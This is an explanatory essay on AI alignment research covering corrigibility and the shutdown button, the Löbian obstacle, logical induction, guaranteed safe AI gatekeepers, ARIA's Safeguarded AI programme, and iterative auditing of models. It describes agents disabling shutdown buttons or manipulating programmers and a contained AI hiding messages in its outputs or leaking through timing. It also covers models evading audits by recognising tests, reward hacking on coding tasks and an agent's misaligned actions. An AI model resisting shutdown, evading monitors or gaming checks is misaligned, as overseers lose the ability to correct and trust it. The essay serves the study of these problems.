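Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a very simple form of correction, which is a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a final action. It chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The aim is to find a way of assigning values that meets five conditions:

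1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

It is easy to make a simple machine stop at the press of a button, but hard to do the same with an agent that can consider disabling the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building another agent without one.

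Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down on command is worth 2. The programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and disabling the button reduces the agent's payoff by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it disables the button, its payoff is 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

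The obvious remedy is to make shutting down more valuable, but Soares and colleagues prove that the value can be too low or too high. There is always a value below which the agent will give up some value to avoid a press. In this example it is 8, since leaving the button alone would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, the same as disabling it. If shutting down were worth 14, leaving the button alone would be worth 12, while making sure that somebody pressed it would be worth 14. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might then do something harmful to get the programmers to press it.

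Soares and colleagues reject two other simple remedies. One is to penalise deception and manipulation. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers would then have reason to look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread, where it would compete with the heating coil. The other remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent tasked with maximising people's inner satisfaction may listen carefully to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them.

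A more promising idea is to make the agent indifferent to being destroyed. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest sign of defection. A sufficiently intelligent AI would take control of the detonator or the person, but if it were indifferent to being destroyed, it would have no reason to do so.

In the button example, the designers can add a compensation of 8 whenever the agent shuts down on command. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not somebody presses it, while disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent also gains nothing by getting somebody to press it.

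The compensation must also depend on the agent's earlier actions, so that the two cases stay equal. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. You divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one you keep, but the casino tops up the blue box to match the red. The best strategy is to put all the money in the red box and ignore the coin. Similarly, an indifferent agent acts as though nobody will ever press the button.

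The agent therefore won't give up even 0.1 utility to keep the button working. Suppose a wire is about to fail and repairing it would use up 0.1. If the agent repairs the wire, it gets 9.9 from normal operation, and the compensation gives it the same for shutting down. If it doesn't, it gets 10 whatever the programmers do, so it lets the wire fail. The guide gives a similar example of an AI that coordinates drones. The AI won't give up any of its normal work to make sure the drones could land safely after a shutdown, because the compensation makes a careful shutdown and a reckless one equally valuable. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says a solution should make the AI want to preserve the switch, and indifference alone doesn't do that.

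New information can also bring back the incentive to interfere. Say the designers set the value of shutting down at 10 because the agent expects its normal work to be worth 10. If it later learns that the work will be worth only 5, it gains by getting somebody to press the button. If it learns that the work will be worth 15, it gains by preventing a press.

Soares and colleagues therefore explained why several natural designs fail, but did not find one that met all five conditions. Some later results are more general. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about agents that satisfy seemingly modest conditions on rational choice. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the theorems show that such agents will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so, and that qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience,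 can strengthen this incentive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, no reward can meet all five conditions across a class of problems in which the agent can tamper with its own reward or shut down. A December 2025 paper by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, cited in *The Law of Stop*, concludes that the agent should care infinitely more about not evading shutdown than about any task.

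An impossibility proof covers only agents that meet its assumptions, so other researchers have tried changing those assumptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a construction that is supposed to make an AI accept changes to its goal, whatever the goal is. This would be an advance on the off-switch game, an earlier result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that game, an AI accepts shutdown because it is trying to satisfy a human's preferences and is unsure what they are, but getting an AI to try to satisfy those preferences is much of what makes alignment difficult.

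*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the problem instead. It considers shutdown requests of any kind, but only in specified circumstances. It also drops the condition that the agent must not cause these requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to turn it off. That is reasonable, but the condition was meant to rule out an agent that does harm to get its button pressed.

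### The Löbian obstacle

A shutdown button is not much use if the agent can build a successor that ignores it. Before building a successor, an agent should make sure that the successor will behave well, but it can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would be no more intelligent than the agent. The agent has to judge the successor in general terms. Soares and Fallenstein call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

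In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem using agents that act only on proofs:

1. Agent A uses a formal system, T, which consists of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
2. A is considering whether to build B, a more intelligent agent that follows the same rule and uses the same system.
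3. A can't predict what B will do. It does know that B will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
4. To approve B, A has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".

Step 4 is hard for A, even though A relies on T for all its own decisions, because A has to prove the step in T. The obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, for any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T also proves S.

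So A can take step 4 for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. A would then have to prove B's actions safe one by one, which it was trying to avoid. A's designers also cannot choose a system that proves its own reliability for every statement. Such a system would prove its reliability for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

One way around this is for A to use a stronger system, T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true. A can then approve a successor B that uses only T, but B can't approve a successor as strong as itself. A line of self-improving agents would have to start with a supply of extra axioms and lose one with each generation, whereas self-improvement is meant to make each generation stronger.

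Soares and Fallenstein think the obstacle matters even though no practical AI would act only on proofs. They argue that an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself should have very high confidence in the result, and that people who need such confidence, as in autopilot software, often turn to formal logic. They also report that many of the same difficulties arise in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

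When they wrote their agenda, only partial solutions existed. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the problem while working on something else, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." His announcement did not include the proof, so readers could not check it. Even a complete solution would ensure only that each agent could trust its successor to keep to the same standard of safety, so if the programmers had defined safety wrongly, every generation would keep to the wrong definition.

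### Logical induction

Suppose a ball dropped into a box of tracks and levers comes out of one of two chutes. You may know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because you haven't worked it out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from its design. Real reasoners are nearly always unsure of some of what follows from what they know, and Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty.

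Researchers had tried for decades to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody had proved or disproved. Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computer could approximate it. In July 2016, MIRI said it would soon announce a breakthrough, which was *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues.

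"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every day, the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow but reliable process keeps adding to a list of proved statements. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and a computer must be able to work out its trades reasonably quickly. On any given day, a trader's holdings have a value for each way of settling the open statements that is consistent with what the process has established so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these values, its losses stay within some fixed limit but its gains have no limit. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit its prices.

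Suppose the reasoner prices the claim "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.5 for every large n. A trader could sell one share in each claim for 0.5. If the digits are evenly spread, as mathematicians expect, the trader would pay out 1 about one time in ten and make about 0.4 a share on average. By starting with small trades, it could limit its possible losses while its gains kept growing. A reasoner that meets the criterion can't let this continue, so its prices must approach 0.1 unless some quick method predicts the digits better than that.

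Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, and prove that any reasoner that meets it has many good properties. The price of each statement converges to a limit, and these limits behave as probabilities should. For example, the limits for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Provable statements have a limiting price of 1, and statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove have one strictly between 0 and 1. If a quick program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to price them close to 1, often long before anybody could prove them individually.

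A logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and comes to trust the probabilities it will assign in the future. Because this trust is approximate, it avoids some of the paradoxes behind the Löbian obstacle. But the result concerns one reasoner's beliefs over time, and does not establish that an agent should build a different agent and let it act.

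The guarantees describe what happens eventually, generally without a bound on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with any others, and it will still be a logical inductor. It could price "0 = 1" at 0.99 for its first billion days. Some trader could make a lot of money during those days, but only a finite amount, and the criterion rules out only unlimited gains.

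You therefore can't tell from the fact that a system meets the criterion whether its beliefs are sensible today. This hardly matters for most mathematical purposes, but it matters a great deal for a critical try, because people would have to rely on the system's judgement at a particular moment. A theorem could give assurance at that moment only if it bounded the system's errors after a given amount of computation. The paper's algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

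Logical induction did much better as deconfusion. It provided a precise standard for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, which nobody had satisfactorily described before, and an algorithm showing that a computer could meet that standard. Soares thinks logical inductors offer at least a clue about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but he does not think they fully explain how such reasoning works.

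### Who does the work now

MIRI made policy its priority in 2024 and no longer has an agent foundations team. Independent researchers and small groups continue the research. Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which looks for mathematical guarantees about agents that learn. Alex Altair leads Dovetail, another small group. Charitable grant-makers, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have supported this kind of work.

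The shutdown problem has spread furthest beyond MIRI. Thornley wrote his theorems partly to interest academic philosophers and decision theorists. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* in March 2026. *The Law of Stop* brings the problem into the debate over how to govern AI agents.

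## Guaranteed safe AI: checking actions against a model of the world

Agent foundations researchers want to understand how a powerful AI would reason, whereas guaranteed safe AI would let people use such an AI without that understanding. The AI proposes an action, which takes effect only if a separate program can confirm that the consequences will be acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues named this family of designs in 2024. Four of them, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had realised at the Bletchley summit on AI safety how similar their plans were.

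### World model, specification and verifier

In an invented example, an AI runs a cooling plant that is at 47 degrees and must never go above 50. Running the plant warmer saves electricity, so its owners want it as warm as is safe. At each step the AI proposes a temperature change, and disturbances such as the weather can then raise or lower the temperature by up to 1 degree.

- The safety specification is that the temperature stays at or below 50.
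- The world model is a formula. The next temperature is the current one, plus the proposed change, plus a disturbance somewhere between −1 and 1.
- The verifier checks whether the specification holds for every disturbance the model allows.

If the AI proposes a rise of 2 degrees, the verifier certifies it, because the worst case is 47 + 2 + 1 = 50. The verifier refuses a rise of 3 degrees, because the worst case is then 51. Neither calculation depends on how the AI arrived at its proposal.

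Without a world model, the verifier could only compare the AI's outputs with its inputs. It could, for instance, enforce a rule against proposing rises of more than 2, but that rule would not help if the plant were already at 49.

For a rise of 2, the model gives only a range of temperatures, from 48 to 50, but that is enough for the proof. If disturbances never exceed 1 degree, the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can happen and possibly some that can't. The verifier therefore refuses some actions that would have been harmless, such as a rise of 3 when the disturbance turns out to be zero or negative.

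The model also gives no probabilities for the disturbances. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both uncertainty that can be expressed as probabilities and uncertainty that can't be given defensible probabilities (Knightian uncertainty). In their formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. They suggest treating people similarly. The model would allow a range of possible behaviours for an operator rather than predict one, and the verifier would have to check them all. Critics doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy model of a setting much more complicated than a cooling plant.

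Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that an AI could satisfy completely, unlike the reward that developers usually train an AI to maximise. This removes the pressure to go further, since a plant at 49 degrees meets the limit as well as one at 10. But the specification covers only what somebody wrote into it. This one covers only temperature, so a command that kept the plant at 49 degrees by venting poisonous refrigerant would pass.

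Dalrymple and colleagues admit that specifications get harder to write as an AI's work becomes more open-ended. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, you would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what might happen if people followed the advice. Sometimes a whole system's behaviour is easier to specify than the behaviour of its parts. For example, it is easier to formally define a rule that a self-driving car must not hit anyone than to define what counts as recognising a pedestrian correctly.

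Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, because if it makes a mistake or cheats, the proof fails the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

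| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against their own models | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | A standard set of tests |
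| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
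| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a figure for how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

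The cooling plant's specification is at level 3. Its world model is also at about level 3 if experts have audited it, and would reach level 4 if someone proved it was a sound abstraction of the physics. The verifier is at level 10, because anyone can check that 47 + 2 + 1 is 50. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. They also expect real systems to mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of their own sensors and a weaker model of the people around them.

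### Three kinds of guarantee

A specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy π (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range that people have declared permissible. This definition can allow some risk, although critics sometimes take "guaranteed" to mean a promise that nothing can go wrong. For the plant, ψ might be the highest probability of exceeding 50 degrees that the model allows.

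Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, distinguishes proofs by how much assurance they provide in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The certificate for the rise of 2 is a yes-or-no proof that, if the world model is right, the temperature cannot exceed 50.

A proven bound on a probability is weaker. Suppose the AI proposes a rise of 2.5 degrees, for which the worst case is 50.5, so the verifier can't prove that the plant will stay within the limit of 50. If the engineers know that the chance of a disturbance above half a degree is at most 1%, the verifier can still prove that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1%. Somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and over what period. If the AI took the same risk a hundred times, the individual bounds would add up to 100%, so they would no longer guarantee anything about the whole period.

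The weakest kind is a proof that an estimate converges with more computation. The verifier might repeatedly simulate the plant with random disturbances and count how often it overheats. The proof shows that this estimate will eventually approach the true probability in the model, but not how close it is now. Suppose a more detailed model includes a pump fault that occurs once in a million steps and always overheats the plant. If nothing else could overheat the plant, a thousand simulated steps would have a 99.9% chance of missing the fault and producing an estimate of zero.

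Logical induction has the same weakness. A level 8 verifier would avoid it by putting a limit on what the search hasn't covered yet.

### The backup controller

Certifying each step separately isn't enough. Suppose the AI raises the temperature by 2 and the worst possible disturbance brings the plant to 50. If the AI then leaves the temperature alone, the next disturbance could push it to 51. To rule this out in advance, the verifier would have to prove something about what the AI will choose at every later step, which is very hard if the AI is a large neural network.

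A backup controller makes it unnecessary. Suppose the backup is a simple program that can cool the plant by 2 degrees per step. Even with the worst disturbances, the temperature falls by at least 1 degree per step. Engineers can therefore prove once and for all that if the backup takes over at 50 degrees or below, the plant will stay in that range for as long as the backup runs.

After that, the verifier only has to prove that each proposal will leave the plant in a state from which the backup can recover it. The 2-degree rise passes, because from 50 degrees the backup would bring the plant down to 49 or lower at the next step. If the AI's next proposal fails the check, the backup takes over, so the proof no longer depends on what the AI will decide later.

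A plant can be within the limit and still be unrecoverable. If the backup's pumps took one step to start, the temperature could drift up a degree in the meantime, so the backup could keep the plant within the limit only from 49 or below. The verifier would then have to reject the rise of 2, even though that rise alone can't break the limit, and certify a rise of at most 1.

Ammann describes an existing design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture, which looks at least two steps ahead and switches to the backup if the AI is about to leave the recoverable region. She presents it as an answer to the objection that guarantees will hold only over periods too short to be useful, because a short guarantee is enough if there is always a safe way to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching a system off may not be safe, as when the system is controlling a moving car.

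They also want to monitor the system as it runs and hand control to the backup if observations contradict the world model. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions than the AI does. In the plant, it would keep the temperature at or below 50 even if disturbances reached 2 degrees. But monitoring is useful only if people can survive the first sign that the model is wrong. If the first unexpected disturbance measures 1.5 degrees and comes just after a rise of 2, the plant is already at 50.5 when the alarm sounds.

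### Containment for a limited range of AI

Ammann presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain a powerful AI securely and still get useful work out of it, without necessarily changing its goals. She does not claim that it solves the alignment of superintelligence or that it will definitely succeed, but she argues that it deserves serious investment.

She has in mind an AI more capable than systems that could already help malicious people cause large-scale harm. It may be able to manipulate anyone who talks to it, copy itself out of the laboratory, or do research that improves it. But it can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. That limit matters because an AI that could do so might act through effects that no world model includes.

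Ammann thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, as in managing electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She hopes to make the approach general by using the same workflow to produce many narrow applications.

Even a narrow application could give a contained AI a way to influence people. In the cooling plant, any rise up to 2 degrees passes the check, so the AI could hide a message in the decimal places of the number it chose. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the task were to propose the largest rise that passes, the AI could only answer 2 or decline to answer, which would convey at most one bit. She would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice could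 carry.

A commenter on her essay points out that information might still leak through how long the AI takes to answer or how much energy it uses. Another asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the answer is to use such AIs only for tasks whose solutions people can prove sound and unique, this commenter asks roughly how much economically valuable work that covers.

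Ammann was partly answering Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings that exclude ordinary language when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He grants that different people often make the two arguments. He attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the 2024 paper and had an offer to be a co-author, but he calls the proposal "vaporware" and does not believe the paper's central claims.

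His complaint about scope is partly justified. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their proposal as a family of strategies for solving the AI safety problem "in general", including for AI more intelligent than humans. Their examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and a "climate agent" that would design geoengineering schemes. Ammann's version is much easier to defend, but it leaves out much of what people now use AI for.

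Containment addresses the problem of a single critical try by limiting what the AI can do. If the gatekeeper (the system that blocks unverified actions) works, the AI behind it can't take control even if it tries. In Carlsmith's terms, the contained AI has no decisive strategic advantage, so running it is not a critical try. Ammann hopes people could then use the AI to secure software and infrastructure, leaving fewer weaknesses for any uncontained AI to exploit.

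This only works if the containment holds. If a sufficiently capable AI got one harmful action past the gatekeeper, people might be unable to repair the gatekeeper afterwards, and its first serious failure would then be the critical one. A gatekeeper in one laboratory also does not protect against an AI that another laboratory runs without one.

### Proof as the only path

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make a much stronger claim. They propose building artificial general intelligence so that it provably satisfies requirements that people have set. They argue that advanced AI will soon make this technically feasible, and that this approach is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI".

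In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argues that ordinary guardrails try to prevent harm, but that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough". He wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, because then no amount of intelligence would help the adversary. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro similarly argues that a complex system without a formal proof of safety very probably has weaknesses, and that a sufficiently powerful AI will find and exploit them.

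Software proofs alone can't meet this standard, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that have physics-based proofs, including a proof that they will reveal any tampering. Engineers would then combine these into larger systems and verify each layer in terms of the layer below. Where possible, they would also replace neural networks with ordinary, verifiable programs, either by having an AI write the program or by extracting the algorithm that a network had learned. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) calls the first method "vericoding" and reports that his team is applying it to the messaging app Signal.

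Omohundro would apply such a proof to machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine cannot make any others, whatever an AI instructs it to do. Ammann suggests a more ambitious proof, which would model how every protein in a virus interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells to show that the virus can't get in. Omohundro's version is more manageable, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are harmless to people, because the proof doesn't cover that.

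The claim that proof is the only path to a guarantee is almost true by definition if a guarantee has to be a proof. Omohundro's substantive claim is that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. This is plausible for software under attack from a much more capable adversary. The argument is weaker for an AI that isn't trying to attack anything, and Tegmark and Omohundro would need to show that nobody could have good grounds for trusting such an AI without a proof.

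The 2024 paper, which both co-authored, is more cautious. It recommends a range of safety research, including ordinary testing, and describes another possible route to a quantitative guarantee: researchers might extract an understandable policy from a neural network and prove things about it directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this will often be harder, though they call it an empirical question. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. They also note that even a perfect model of physics would not tell you whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells.

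Tegmark and Omohundro are betting that people can prove enough before the critical try that the outcome won't depend on luck or on learning from failure. Further tries would be unnecessary if a proof covered every relevant danger. But a proof that missed one might make builders confident enough to go ahead with a system they would otherwise have left alone.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI began at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million in funding, and its first director was David Dalrymple, joint lead author of the 2024 paper.

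*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, describes a gatekeeper that would rely on advanced AI. Some AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, and people would review every change. Other AI models would search for proofs, and a small trusted program would check them. Further training would make the AI under test easier to verify. One sample specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

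Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each of which was to answer a common objection:

- Scaffolding would develop the languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs, to answer the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine learning would train a controller with verified safety bounds that also outperformed unverified ones in simulation, to answer the objection that verified AI can't compete.
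- Applications would put such a system into real use, to answer the objection that nobody would adopt it.

The programme aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple ultimately hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade rival developers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would have reason to keep such an agreement if it made unrestricted AI safe in under 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of that AI's potential value. Such an agreement would address the weakness of containing AI in only one laboratory, but nearly everyone would have to agree to it.

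The programme changed direction before it reached that point. In November 2025, it dropped the machine-learning area, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and he would probably have rejected every application. ARIA moved the money to the scaffolding area, which it now calls tooling.

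ARIA then cancelled a second round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. It had wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an ordinary chat service. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it says has proved false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director.

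In her new version of *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by letting large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and control systems. The original plan was to contain the most dangerous AI, whereas the new one would leave such an AI with fewer weaknesses to exploit. Ammann leaves open whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme doesn't require blind trust in these models, but she says that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

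Cybersecurity already has a convincing precedent. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components including the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. That work took a lot of skilled labour, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make it practical on a larger scale. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under its rolling call for further proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they verify.

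The programme has so far delivered mainly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 funded theory projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on agent foundations. The theory teams' joint task is to write a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for parts of a system. Another team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is now working with companies on possible products. ARIA is still building and testing the open-source toolkit, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

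## The case for learning by iteration

ARIA had to rewrite its plan within two years because AI advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. People who favour learning by iteration think nearly every alignment plan will need this sort of revision, so they want to find each plan's faults early. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says no current alignment plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of iteration.

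### What real systems can teach

Much of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky concerns how learned systems behave outside their training conditions. Christiano thinks this is a subtle question that researchers mostly can't answer yet but can learn a lot about in advance. If he is right, nobody should be confident in the conclusion of an argument that relies on several claims about generalisation. Experiments could check some of those claims individually.

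Analogies are a poor substitute for experiments. Soares compares training to evolution, but Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks that if someone had been breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would quite likely have both qualities across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the breeding programme, it plausibly wouldn't break down until far beyond current human abilities. The two analogies suggest very different odds for alignment, and we can't find out which one training resembles by thinking harder about evolution or breeding.

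Theorists who get no feedback may also work on the wrong problem. MIRI failed to find a formula for corrigibility, but Christiano considers this weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. Society has spent very little effort on the question, and he thinks MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He also complains that Yudkowsky tends to become pessimistic about a whole line of research when one technique fails. A line of research succeeds if any version of it works, and researchers will choose later versions after seeing how earlier ones failed.

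Christiano expects some warning before AI systems develop dangerous abilities. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide what they can do. Before an AI system can design molecular machinery, people should therefore have seen one do something slightly less impressive. He also expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks that gave quick feedback, working at first alongside many humans. People could check such work at many points.

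The case for iteration is stronger for abilities than for motives. Training penalises a system for concealing an ability that would have earned it a higher score, but it doesn't penalise a motive that never affects the score. Christiano accepts that beyond some level of capability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training, because doing so would preserve their influence. So iteration should give fairly good warning of the next system's abilities, but less reliable warning of its choices.

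### Catching misalignment without solving it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, which the developer of the Claude models published in 2025, turns the preference for trial and error into a plan. The bumpers are the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early systems that are about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields:

1. Train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, using existing methods.
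2. Audit it at several points during training, using many different methods. Some look inside the network, and others try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the cause in the training data, the logs and earlier versions of the model.
4. Go back to a point before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
5. When the warning signs stop, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If serious signs reappear, return to step 3.

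If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developer should change the plan and explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

Anthropic's essay largely concedes Yudkowsky's complaint that developers don't understand what they are building. It predicts that their understanding will remain closer to today's machine-learning engineering than to aerospace engineering. It gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety because a definitive solution could easily take many years, and competition may not allow developers to wait. The essay proposes relying on detection instead, because some known technique could probably catch any early system misaligned enough to cause irreparable harm. This thinking has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

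No single check is reliable enough, so the plan calls for about half a dozen largely independent ones. If each of six checks misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the misses are independent, all six will miss it less than once in a thousand times. But if a shared weakness, such as the model's ability to recognise tests, defeats every check at once 5% of the time, adding more checks with the same weakness can't bring the overall miss rate below 5%.

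The essay acknowledges another problem with repeated attempts. Developers who retrain a model until it passes the checks may be selecting for models that evade them. Suppose the checks together miss 1% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers will need about two attempts on average, and the model that passes will have about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, they will need about fifty attempts on average, and that chance rises to about 50%.

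The number of failed attempts is evidence about whether to trust the final result. Anthropic suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much. But a developer who needed thousands of attempts should still distrust the result unless the checks almost never missed anything.

The essay says that its assumptions will probably start to fail once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning. By then, Anthropic hopes, earlier systems will be helping with safety research. But the critical try might come sooner, because AI systems with roughly human abilities could copy themselves and come to outnumber people, as *High-level hopes for AI alignment* points out. In that case the bumpers would have to work during the critical try itself.

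### Do the fixes last?

Anthropic gives one example from its own products, in which it found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks while training Claude 3.7. That is, the model was finding ways to score well without doing the work as intended. Adjusting the usual training methods partly solved the problem. The essay calls this a limited early example, and it doesn't quantify the improvement or test the same fix on a stronger model.

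OpenAI ran a more direct test of a fix after a model designed to work on its own for long periods pursued misaligned actions inside the company. It built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, then replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the monitor improved detection of failures the company already knew about. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, and it doesn't show that the model had become less inclined to misbehave.

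A fix supports relying on iteration at the critical try only if it keeps working as models become stronger, and neither example shows that. There is also a specific reason to worry that fixes will seem to last longer than they do.

### When a model recognises a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study with OpenAI. During an experimental training run, the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

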